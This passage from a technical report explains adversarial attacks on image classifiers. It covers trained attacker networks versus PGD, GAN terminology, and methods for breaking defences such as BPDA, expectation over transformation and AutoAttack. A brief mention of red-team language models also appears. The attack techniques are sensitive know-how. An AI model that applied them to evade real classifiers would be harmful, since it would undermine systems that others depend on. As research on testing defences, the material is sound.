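| PGD, 100 steps from 50 starts | 10,000 | about 64 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 200,000 gradients | 400,000 | 2 |

The last two rows overstate the network's advantage, because it doesn't match the quality of such thorough searches. A fairer comparison includes the computation needed to handle its failures. The attacker network for "zebra" with the simplest redrawing design succeeded on 88.2% of images. If the attacker checks each result with one more pass and runs 20 steps of PGD on the 11.8% that fail, the average is 6.7 passes per image, compared with 40 for running PGD on every image. Training the network then saves computation overall after about 19,200 images.

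Tuning adds to the computation. Baluja and Fischer chose their settings with trial runs of 1,600 steps, each a quarter as long as the final training. Ten such runs would raise the break-even point against 20-step PGD from 16,400 images to about 57,000. A second target label requires training a second network, while PGD can change its target without extra computation. NAG takes even more computation to train, since it goes through 10,000 training images at least 60 times. At about seven network passes per image, 60 rounds take about 4.2 million passes, as many as 20-step PGD uses on 105,000 images.

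Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN generated 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. If training AdvGAN took one hour, its total time, including training, would drop below the optimisation attack's after about 330 images, but below FGSM's only after at least 60 million.

The count starts again whenever the classifier changes, because the old attacker network no longer works well enough. In Baluja and Fischer's transfer tests, an attacker network's success rate fell from 82.5% to 15.7% against a classifier that differed only in its starting weights. If the classifier's owner retrains it every week and an attacker wants 5,000 adversarial examples a week, PGD with 20 steps takes 200,000 passes a week, while retraining and running an attacker network takes 645,000. Retraining from the old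 attacker network's weights might take fewer passes than starting afresh, and a search over TREMBA's codes can adapt to a changed classifier without any retraining, though it needs some queries.

An attacker may care more about access or speed than about total computation. PGD needs the classifier's weights for every new image, whereas a trained network needs them only during training. Someone who had the weights briefly could therefore keep producing adversarial examples after losing access, until the owner replaced the model. A video camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, which is enough for a network that takes 0.28 milliseconds but not for a long search. Researchers testing a classifier have the weights and can wait, and their test sets usually have 10,000 images or fewer, so PGD normally takes less computation and produces a stronger attack for them.

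## How generative adversarial networks differ, and the names that mix them up

An attacker network and the generator in a GAN are both neural networks that produce pictures, and both learn from the gradients of another network that evaluates those pictures. The main difference is that the classifier under attack has fixed weights, while the GAN's discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest output.

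| | GAN training | PGD on one picture | Training an attacker network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of both networks | The pixels | The attacker network's weights |
| What stays frozen | Nothing for longer than a few steps | The classifier | The classifier |
| What counts as success | Samples that match the real data | A wrong label within the budget | Wrong labels on new pictures |
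| Where it ends | Ideally, when the discriminator returns 1/2 for everything | At a wrong label, or after a set number of steps | When success on held-out pictures stops improving |

In their 2014 experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator update with one generator update. During a generator update, the discriminator's weights stay fixed. The training program backpropagates through the discriminator to the generated picture, and then to the generator's weights. An attacker network learns from a classifier in the same way. If the discriminator were never updated again, the rest of the generator's training would be an attack on it.

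The two kinds of training also share a numerical problem. Early on, a generator's pictures are so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects them. If it returns 0.001 for a picture, the generator's original loss, $\log(1-D)$, changes at a rate of only 0.001 for each unit of the discriminator's logit, so the generator learns almost nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest maximising $\log D$ instead, which changes at a rate of 0.999. The logarithm in Poursaeed and colleagues' fooling loss has much the same effect.

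Success is much easier to measure for an attack than for a GAN, since a researcher only has to count wrong labels. To score their generator, Goodfellow and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to its samples and computed how probable real test pictures were under it. On MNIST, the GAN scored 225, ahead of 214 for the best of three older methods. On a collection of faces, it scored 2,057, behind an older method with 2,110. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that this kind of estimate varies a lot and works poorly for data with many dimensions.

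### Why one half is the ideal ending

For any fixed generator, the GAN paper derives the best possible discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is how often picture $x$ occurs in the real data, and $p_g(x)$ is how often the generator produces it. Suppose a picture makes up 3% of the real data and 1% of the generator's output. The best discriminator returns 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75, and the generator can improve its score by producing that picture more often. Once the picture makes up 3% of both, the best discriminator returns 0.5. If the two distributions match everywhere, it returns 0.5 for every picture.

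When the generator is perfect, 1/2 is the correct probability for the discriminator to output, because half of the pictures it receives are real and nothing in a picture shows where it came from. The classifier that labelled a panda "gibbon" made a mistake that a better classifier would have avoided. An attack therefore exposes a weakness in one particular classifier, whereas no discriminator could do better than chance against a perfect generator.

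A value of 1/2 doesn't show that a generator is good, because a discriminator that has learned nothing can also return 1/2. Real GANs also seldom reach the ideal. The proof assumes that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly, and Goodfellow and colleagues concede that it doesn't apply to neural networks, where training adjusts weights. Two years later, in the talk *Introduction to Generative Adversarial Networks*, Goodfellow (2016) warned that training may never approach the balance point. In practice, someone has to decide when the samples are good enough.

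### Mode collapse is a failure only for a GAN

The best-known failure of GAN training is mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same picture whatever random numbers it receives. Goodfellow attributes it to the order of the two optimisations. If the discriminator adapts fully to every change in the generator, the generator has to match the whole data distribution. If the generator instead adapts fully to a fixed discriminator, the optimal result is to produce only the picture that this discriminator rates most likely to be real. The GAN paper calls this "the Helvetica scenario" and warns against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

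An attacker has no reason to avoid such a collapse, since it can produce a useful universal perturbation, like the piece of a soccer ball that Baluja and Fischer's network added to every picture. Mopuri and colleagues needed their diversity term only because they wanted many different perturbations.

### The 2014 disclaimer

The GAN paper already reports that people "sometimes confused" GANs with adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues write that people find adversarial examples by applying gradient-based optimisation directly to the input of a classification network, to get inputs that resemble the data but receive the wrong label. They describe adversarial examples as mainly a tool for showing that neural networks behave strangely, not a way to train a generative model.

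The difference in method has since become less clear, because trained attacker networks don't run a separate optimisation for each input and Square Attack doesn't use gradients. The description "mainly a tool for analysis" also sounds dated now, because so much later work is about security. The purposes still differ, since GAN training is meant to produce a model that imitates the data and an attack is meant to make a classifier err.

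Goodfellow and colleagues also saw a connection between adversarial examples and GANs. Adversarial examples show that a network can confidently recognise a class in a picture that has none of the features people would look for. A generator might therefore fool its discriminator with meaningless patterns instead of realistic pictures, which they suggested could make GAN training inefficient. Unlike a frozen classifier, the discriminator can respond, because its next update trains it to treat those patterns as fakes. But a generator that keeps finding new meaningless patterns makes little progress towards realism. Their paper reports no experiment on how often this happens.

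### Who the adversary is

In the GAN paper, the generator is "pitted against an adversary: a discriminative model", so the adversary is the network that inspects the pictures. Papers about attacks use the word for the opposite role, the one that produces the inputs. Xiao and colleagues, for example, write of an adversary who adds small perturbations to fool a learning system.

The word "adversary" can also refer to something other than a person. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Adversarial Training* calls the network that learns to perturb inputs the adversary and the classifier the defender. In the name of Mopuri and colleagues' "Network for Adversary Generation", the adversary is the perturbation that the network generates. Burst (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, an overview of language processing from Heidelberg University, uses "adversaries" for the finished adversarial examples.

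The phrase "adversarial loss" is just as confusing. Xiao and colleagues use it for the GAN term in AdvGAN's objective, which rewards realistic pictures, but they write the term that rewards fooling the classifier as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. Someone who reads only the formulas could easily mistake $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial loss.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

In a question-and-answer session on 28 July 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, named "adversarial training (also called GAN for Generative Adversarial Networks)" as the most important recent advance in deep learning, according to KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview*. He called this, with its variations, the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years. The remark became famous with the name changed. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gui, Sun and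 colleagues, 2020) quotes him as saying that "GANs" were the most interesting idea, which keeps his meaning but hides that he had called them "adversarial training".

By then, researchers also used "adversarial training" to mean training a classifier on adversarial examples. Both meanings appeared in December 2016 at a workshop called "Adversarial Training", part of NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Training*, by the organisers Lopez-Paz, Bottou and Radford, defined the term as machines learning together "by pursuing competing goals" and gave GANs as an example, but the list of workshop topics also included attacks based on adversarial perturbations.

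In his talk at this workshop, Goodfellow called adversarial training "a phrase whose usage is in flux". His own definition, which he meant to be broad, was "Training a model in a worst-case scenario, with inputs chosen by an adversary". His examples included a 1959 program that played a board game against a copy of itself and neural networks trained on adversarial examples. He described GANs as another case, in which one network produces the worst-case input for another.

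This definition fits a classifier trained on adversarial examples very well. In a GAN, it fits only the discriminator, whose inputs come from an opponent. The generator's inputs are random numbers that nobody chose to make its task hard. The generator is normally the network people want to keep, and they usually discard the discriminator.

Teachers and journalists used both meanings in the following years. In TWIML's *Oh so Adversarial, Part I*, a 2017 podcast newsletter, "adversarial training" means setting two networks against each other so that one helps train the other, and "adversarial attacks" refers to the subject of adversarial examples. The newsletter's example is an Apple paper with "Adversarial Training" in its title. Apple's researchers trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look like real photographs, so that they could use the pictures to train a system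 that detects where someone is looking. The paper does not deal with protecting a classifier. Grosse's University of Toronto lecture, *Adversarial Learning*, covers adversarial examples first and then "adversarial training" as a way to learn a better generative model.

In their Boston University lecture *Adversarial Inputs and Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gardos and Considine (2026) use the term only for making classifiers more robust, although most of the lecture is about GANs. Even Xiao and colleagues, whose attack contains a GAN, use the term for the defence. In a recent security paper, the term more likely means the defence, but in a paper about image generation from around 2017, it may well mean GAN training.

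### The same split in language processing

Burst describes both meanings as they appear in work on text. One is training on adversarial examples, and the other is what he calls min-max optimisation, in which parts of a system learn with opposed goals. He calls them "independent concepts" that people should not confuse.

Text is awkward for both adversarial attacks and GANs because words are discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel by one brightness level but cannot move a word slightly towards another word. Researchers can instead perturb the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a network. Burst notes that training on such perturbations improves text classifiers but does not produce actual adversarial sentences, since the perturbed numbers usually match no real word. To fool a system that processes text, attackers add distracting sentences, replace words with synonyms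 or make spelling mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues write that GANs cannot model discrete data because the generator learns from gradients with respect to its output.

Much of the min-max work on text involves neither adversarial examples nor generated sentences. Suppose a company has a classifier that labels book reviews as positive or negative, and wants to use it on reviews of kitchen equipment. It can add a small network, called a domain classifier, that predicts from the main classifier's internal features whether a review is about books or kitchen equipment. The main classifier learns to label reviews correctly while making the domain classifier fail. Its features then contain less information about the subject of a review, so they should work better on both subjects. Researchers also call this adversarial training, although it involves no attack and the finished classifier may be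 as easy to fool as before.

Burst sums up the differences in a table, which lists the players in the example-based method as the model and the adversarial examples. This is slightly misleading, because an example can't learn. The model's opponent is the procedure that makes the examples, and in most such training it follows a fixed recipe like PGD. Burst acknowledges in a note to the table that some systems also train this opponent.

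Burst's example is a 2018 system by Kang and colleagues for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a second network to write new sentences that raised the entailment model's loss, while the entailment model learned to lower it. The structure resembles a GAN's, and Burst calls the entailment model the discriminator. But this discriminator judges entailment, not whether a sentence is real, and the goal is a better entailment model. In this report's terms, the system uses adversarial training with an attacker network.

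Burst also describes a 2018 attack by Zhao and colleagues that uses an ordinary GAN. They trained the GAN to imitate sentences in a compressed form, then trained another network to find the random numbers that correspond to a given sentence. To attack a text classifier, they searched near those numbers for a similar sentence that the classifier mislabeled. The GAN had finished learning before the attack began, as in Song and colleagues' search for unrestricted adversarial pictures.

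### Names that mislead

Several attacks have names that suggest a GAN, but they don't use one. "Generative Adversarial Perturbations", by Poursaeed and colleagues, has no discriminator in its final method. The discriminator is the part of a GAN that makes the generator imitate real data. Poursaeed and colleagues describe their setting as resembling a GAN because a network turns random numbers into a picture. Mopuri and colleagues replaced the discriminator with the frozen classifier.

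Other names use the vocabulary of GANs for methods that defend classifiers. "Defense-GAN" is a defence in which a GAN, trained on ordinary pictures, cleans an input before the classifier sees it. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Adversarial Training* describes an attacker network and a classifier that learn at the same time, as the two networks in a GAN do, but the result is a classifier that should be harder to fool. Gardos and Considine illustrate adversarial training with a 2021 paper on "Generative Adversarial Training", where "adversarial training" refers to the defence.

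| Name | What it is | Does it use a real-or-fake discriminator? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | An attacker network | No |
| Network for Adversary Generation | An attacker network for universal perturbations | No, the frozen classifier replaces it |
| AdvGAN | An attacker network | Yes, alongside the frozen classifier |
| Adversarial generative nets | An attacker network that designs eyeglass frames | Yes, trained on real frames |
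| Defense-GAN | A defence that cleans inputs | Yes, while the GAN is being trained |
| Generative Adversarial Networks for Adversarial Training | A classifier trained together with an attacker network | No, the classifier replaces it |

"Adversarial network" alone is even less informative. *Adversarial Networks*, a data science lecture by Protopapas and Glickman, opens with the question of how vulnerable neural networks are. In a forum thread, *Difference between Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and Adversarial Neural Networks*, a student who had to study both for a school project, under their French names, could find no difference between them. One person replied that GANs were a subset of adversarial neural networks, and another guessed that adversarial neural networks had to do with protection against outside threats. Neither answer could settle the question, because "adversarial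 neural network" has no agreed definition. The student's teacher may have meant a classifier under attack, an attacker network or a GAN.

Software names cause the same confusion. A footnote in the GAN paper directs readers to a code repository named "adversarial". According to its description, preserved in a copy on GitHub under the title *Generative Adversarial Networks*, the repository contains the code and settings for that paper. An online software directory nevertheless presents it as a collection of adversarial attacks and defences. The directory compares it with four real attack libraries and gives sample code for FGSM that imports CleverHans, one of those four. The repository's own description, which mentions only GANs, appears further down the same page.

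### Whether one is a branch of the other

Li, Li and colleagues (2018) list GANs under "Derived Topics" in *Security Matters*, a survey of adversarial machine learning, and write that research on the contest between attackers and classifiers led to GANs. Gardos and Considine similarly tell their students that GANs "use adversarial examples idea to build a really good image generator".

The GAN paper doesn't support this history. It mentions adversarial examples only to distinguish them from GANs, and it names predictability minimisation as the most relevant earlier work with two competing networks. In that method, each hidden unit in one network learns to differ from the value that a second network predicts for it from the other hidden units. TWIML mentions a similar idea in a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, more than twenty years before the panda example. Goodfellow worked on both GANs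 and adversarial examples, so one may have influenced his thinking about the other, but a shared author is weak evidence that one idea came from the other.

The mathematical connection is much stronger. Both GAN training and the training of a robust classifier are minimax problems, in which one side minimises a quantity that the other side maximises:

$$\min_G\max_D\ V(D,G) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

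In the left formula, the discriminator raises the total $V$ and the generator lowers it. In the right formula, the attacker chooses a perturbation for each picture to raise the loss, and training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower it.

In both cases, people usually want the network that does the minimising. For a GAN, that is the network that makes pictures. For adversarial training, it is the network that labels them. The maximising side is mainly there to make the task hard, and Gardos and Considine's slides on one GAN say to discard the discriminator when training is complete. (LeCun saw a use for it as a source of features for other classifiers.)

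An ordinary attack involves only half of the formula on the right. The weights $\theta$ are fixed, so there is no minimisation, only the search for $\delta$. GANs therefore resemble adversarial training much more closely than they resemble adversarial examples. Even that resemblance is not always exact in practice. When a GAN's generator maximises $\log D$, as it did in most practical versions of the original method, the two networks no longer raise and lower the same quantity. Goodfellow notes in the same talk that a single loss can't describe the equilibrium of that game.

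Gui and colleagues write more carefully that adversarial networks, adversarial learning and adversarial examples share an "adversarial idea" but have different objectives. They also include AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best human Go players, because an intermediate version used two competing networks. The shared idea covers Go, spam filtering and image generation, so it is too broad to explain much about how any of them works.

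The security meaning of "adversarial" is older than GANs and caused confusion of its own. According to Li and colleagues, Lowd and Meek used "adversarial learning" for the attacker's task of gathering enough information about a classifier to attack it. Huang and colleagues later used "adversarial machine learning" for the defender's task of finding methods that hold up against an opponent. Today "adversarial machine learning" usually covers both tasks.

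### What to call a learned attacker

Researchers have no standard term for a network trained to produce adversarial examples. "Generator" is the most common, since many of the designs come from GANs. Xiao and colleagues also write "feed-forward network", and Baluja and Fischer call theirs an adversarial transformation network. "Adversary" and "attacker" can mean either the network or the person using it.

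In work on chatbots, the nearest equivalent is a red-team model, a language model that writes prompts intended to make another model misbehave. Developers may train a model for this or instruct an existing one to do it, so a reader can't tell from the name whether any weights changed. In privacy research, an "attack model" is often a classifier that predicts whether a given record was in another model's training data. It is trained and used in an attack, but it doesn't produce adversarial examples.

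A threat model has several names too, including "adversary model", "adversarial model", "attacker model" and "attack setting". *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a summary of research papers, applies "threat model" to users who can send a classifier inputs and see only the predicted class. This threat model is a description and has no weights of its own. Xiao and colleagues' term "semi-whitebox" also describes part of a threat model, in which the attacker needs the classifier's weights while training AdvGAN but not afterwards.

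The verb usually shows whether "attacker model" means a threat model or a network, because researchers assume or state a threat model but train or update a network. For example, "Under our attacker model, queries are free" describes an assumption, while "Our attacker model has eight layers" describes a network.

### Three questions to ask of a paper

A reader can usually work out what a paper is about, whatever its title, by asking:

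1. Whose weights change? If none do, it is an ordinary attack such as PGD. If the network that makes the inputs learns and the classifier is frozen, it is an attacker network. If both sides learn, it may be a GAN or adversarial training.
2. What does the judging network return? A GAN's discriminator returns the probability that a picture is real. A classifier under attack returns a label such as "panda".
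3. What do the researchers measure at the end? For a GAN they measure how closely the samples match real data, for an attack how often the classifier errs, and for a defence how often it is still right.

The third question matters most when the other two give mixed answers. AdvGAN trains a generator and a discriminator while its classifier stays frozen, so it has both kinds of judge. Xiao and colleagues report how often the classifier errs, so AdvGAN is an attack that contains a GAN. In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Adversarial Training*, both networks learn, as in a GAN, but the judge is a classifier and the aim is to make it robust, so the method is adversarial training in the defensive sense. The domain classifier for book and kitchen reviews returns neither a real-or-fake probability nor the label the company wants. The company would judge the result by the main classifier's accuracy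 on kitchen reviews, so the method is neither a GAN nor a defence, even if the paper calls it adversarial training.

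## How a defence is tested, and why so many failed

The developer of a defence usually reports its robust accuracy under some attack. That figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that this one missed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

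Several attacks together give a tighter bound, provided the tester counts an image as lost when any of them fools the classifier. Let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the classifier is still right about image $x_i$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. Then, for $n$ images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(x_i)\ \le\ \min_a\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(x_i)$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy under the single strongest attack. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on 40 of 100 images, and the two sets of images don't overlap. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 20%.

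### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD and most other strong attacks follow the input gradient, so a defence can look robust only because it spoils that gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking. Defensive distillation was an early case, because its large logits made the gradient round to zero. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, and they distinguish three kinds.

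Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image, so a gradient computed for one set of choices is unreliable for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. The gradient through all these runs can shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use.

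Athalye and colleagues devised the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to deal with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the operation that shatters the gradient with a similar one that has a usable gradient. If the operation returns something close to its input, as rounding does, the replacement can return its input unchanged.

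Take an invented classifier with two pixels that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth and then computes the score $2u_1 - 3u_2 + 0.1$ from the rounded values $u_1$ and $u_2$. A positive score gives the correct label. A tiny change in either pixel usually leaves the rounded values alone, so the true gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. With BPDA, the attacker ignores the rounding on the backward pass and gets a gradient of (2, −3). To reduce the score, the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second, here by 0.04 per step with a budget of 0.08:

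| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.5, 0.3 | +0.2 |
| First step | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.5, 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Second step | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.3 |

The first step changes nothing, but the second crosses two rounding thresholds and flips the label. The forward pass has to keep the real rounding, or the attacker would be attacking a different classifier. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement on both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

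One defence tested with BPDA was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The developers had measured a robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80%, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained the network on examples from their own weak attack, so it had never learned to resist a strong one.

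Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. One defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its developers dismissed an attack over many such choices as "computationally impossible". That attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. When a long computation makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can try to avoid differentiating through it. If a cleaning step $g$ leaves every image of the form $h(z)$ unchanged, the attacker can search over $z$ and send $h(z)$ directly to the classifier, without needing the gradient of $g$.

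### Five warning signs

A tester can often detect masked gradients without knowing their cause, because they produce results that should be impossible for a well-run attack. Athalye and colleagues list five:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One gradient step works better than many | An attack with many steps should do at least as well, so it is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Someone with the weights could have run the black-box attack too |
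| Some images survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none | A search guided by gradients should beat guessing |
| A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every perturbation allowed before is still allowed |

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone attacked it with BPDA. The developers' own white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 80%, while examples made for another network and transferred to this one reduced it to 67%.

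These signs can reveal a bad test, but a test can be bad without showing any of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. Some defences with masked gradients show none of the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

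### Two rounds of broken defences

The best-known count of failures dates from 2018, when Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of each had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the attacks couldn't push their accuracy below the level their developers had claimed.

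They concluded that every new defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. The advice spread quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

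Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from major conferences and attacked them with existing techniques. Almost all the defences had been published with adaptive tests, yet the attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows what had gone wrong. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network (the top tenth in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture can change which outputs are kept, making the network's scores jump. The developers designed these jumps to make gradients useless. They reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

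Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, where the developers had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss close to an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though the largest change in the plot was 0.1%. The gradient describes only the slope of one flat stretch, so it gives no information about the jumps.

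Their remedy was to ignore the fine detail and, at every step, estimate the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget. After 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The developers had also tested the defence with transferred examples, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that transferred examples are often weak, because two networks of the same design can differ greatly inside, and can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

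Some of the other failures had simpler causes. One defence ended with the operation $\log(\exp(y))$, which should return $y$ unchanged but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the operation was enough to break the defence. Another defence combined three networks and used random numbers to compute its scores, and it mislabelled an unaltered MNIST digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture until the classifier got it wrong. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92%.

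Many attacks had also failed because they maximised the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a better attack. Several developers had used inconsistent losses, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have missed an adversarial example. Others had attacked only part of their system, or added so many terms to the loss that the search couldn't balance them. No single method would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that "adaptive attacks *cannot* be automated".

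### Inside AutoAttack

Croce and Hein took the opposite approach. They noted that even researchers who tried to follow the field's published guidelines, such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), could get their tests wrong, and they blamed the need to tune each attack by hand. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), they combined four attacks with fixed settings into a battery called AutoAttack:

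1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a loss that compares logits, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong labels.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, aimed at the same nine labels.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Of PGD's settings, the step size most often spoils the attack, so APGD adjusts it automatically. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget and checks progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, then at shorter intervals. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the whole permitted region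 before smaller ones refine the best result.

The loss in the second attack deals with classifiers whose logits are very large. Its basic form is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the true label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true label has a logit of 10 and the next two labels have 8 and 5, the DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the predicted label or the DLR, but it brings the true label's probability so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

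The four attacks fail on different defences, as these CIFAR-10 results at budgets of about 8/255 show. The columns give the accuracy left after each attack, except the last two, which give AutoAttack's result and the developers' own figure.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
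| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

On plain adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result. On the last network, running only the cross-entropy attack would have given 89.5% accuracy under attack for a classifier with no robustness. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB never succeeded, while Square Attack did best because it doesn't depend on gradients.

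Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers that make no random choices. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and the exception differed from its reported figure by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. They also tested nine randomised classifiers, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and seven of those lost more than 10 points.

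Fixed settings make results comparable and make a developer unlikely to run a weak test by accident. They also prevent AutoAttack from adapting to anything unusual in a defence. It won't use BPDA to replace a rounding step or identify a component that can be removed. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. Even without special knowledge of a defence, an attack can do better. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites one that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets "imbalanced gradients", where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a poor direction.

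AutoAttack spends most of its running time on targeted runs. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented at an April 2026 conference, Al-Najjar and Jelasity reported that targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds on one CIFAR-10 network and reduced its accuracy to 67.29%. The standard untargeted version with the DLR loss took 276 seconds and reduced accuracy to 68.23%. Their untargeted version, which uses cross-entropy to choose a starting direction before switching to DLR, reduced it to 67.44% in 275 seconds. This version could make routine testing faster, but it can miss the same weaknesses in unusual defences as the existing attacks.

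### Scores that fell after publication

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but it also lists the lowest robust accuracy measured for each one. In the April 2026 version of its main CIFAR-10 table, with a budget of 8/255, this lowest accuracy is below the AutoAttack result for 16 of the 99 entries, and for 12 of those the gap is less than half a percentage point. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, although the two figures may match for some entries only because nobody has tried a better attack.

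The larger corrections affect networks with an unusual component:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, largest version | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples transferred from the network it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | One more run of APGD and 30 of Square Attack |

MeanSparse, from 2024, adds a component to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Without that component, the network has a listed robust accuracy of 73.71%. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to raise this by about 1.5 percentage points, but its corrected score is slightly below the original network's. A second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94% after correction, which is also below the 71.07% of the network it started from.

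Stable Neural ODE takes a network with a best known accuracy of 66.56% and adds a block that solves a differential equation. The result is also less accurate than the original network. Adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the full defence on images where white-box attacks on the defence itself had failed, which is the second of the five warning signs.

RobustBench warns that AutoAttack may be unreliable for Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All, but not for MeanSparse. This automatic flag is useful, but readers still have to check whether anyone has attacked the added component directly. The k-Winners-Take-All entry is a different network from the one that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16% accuracy, so its 7.40% is not evidence that some robustness survives their attack.

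### AI agents as attackers

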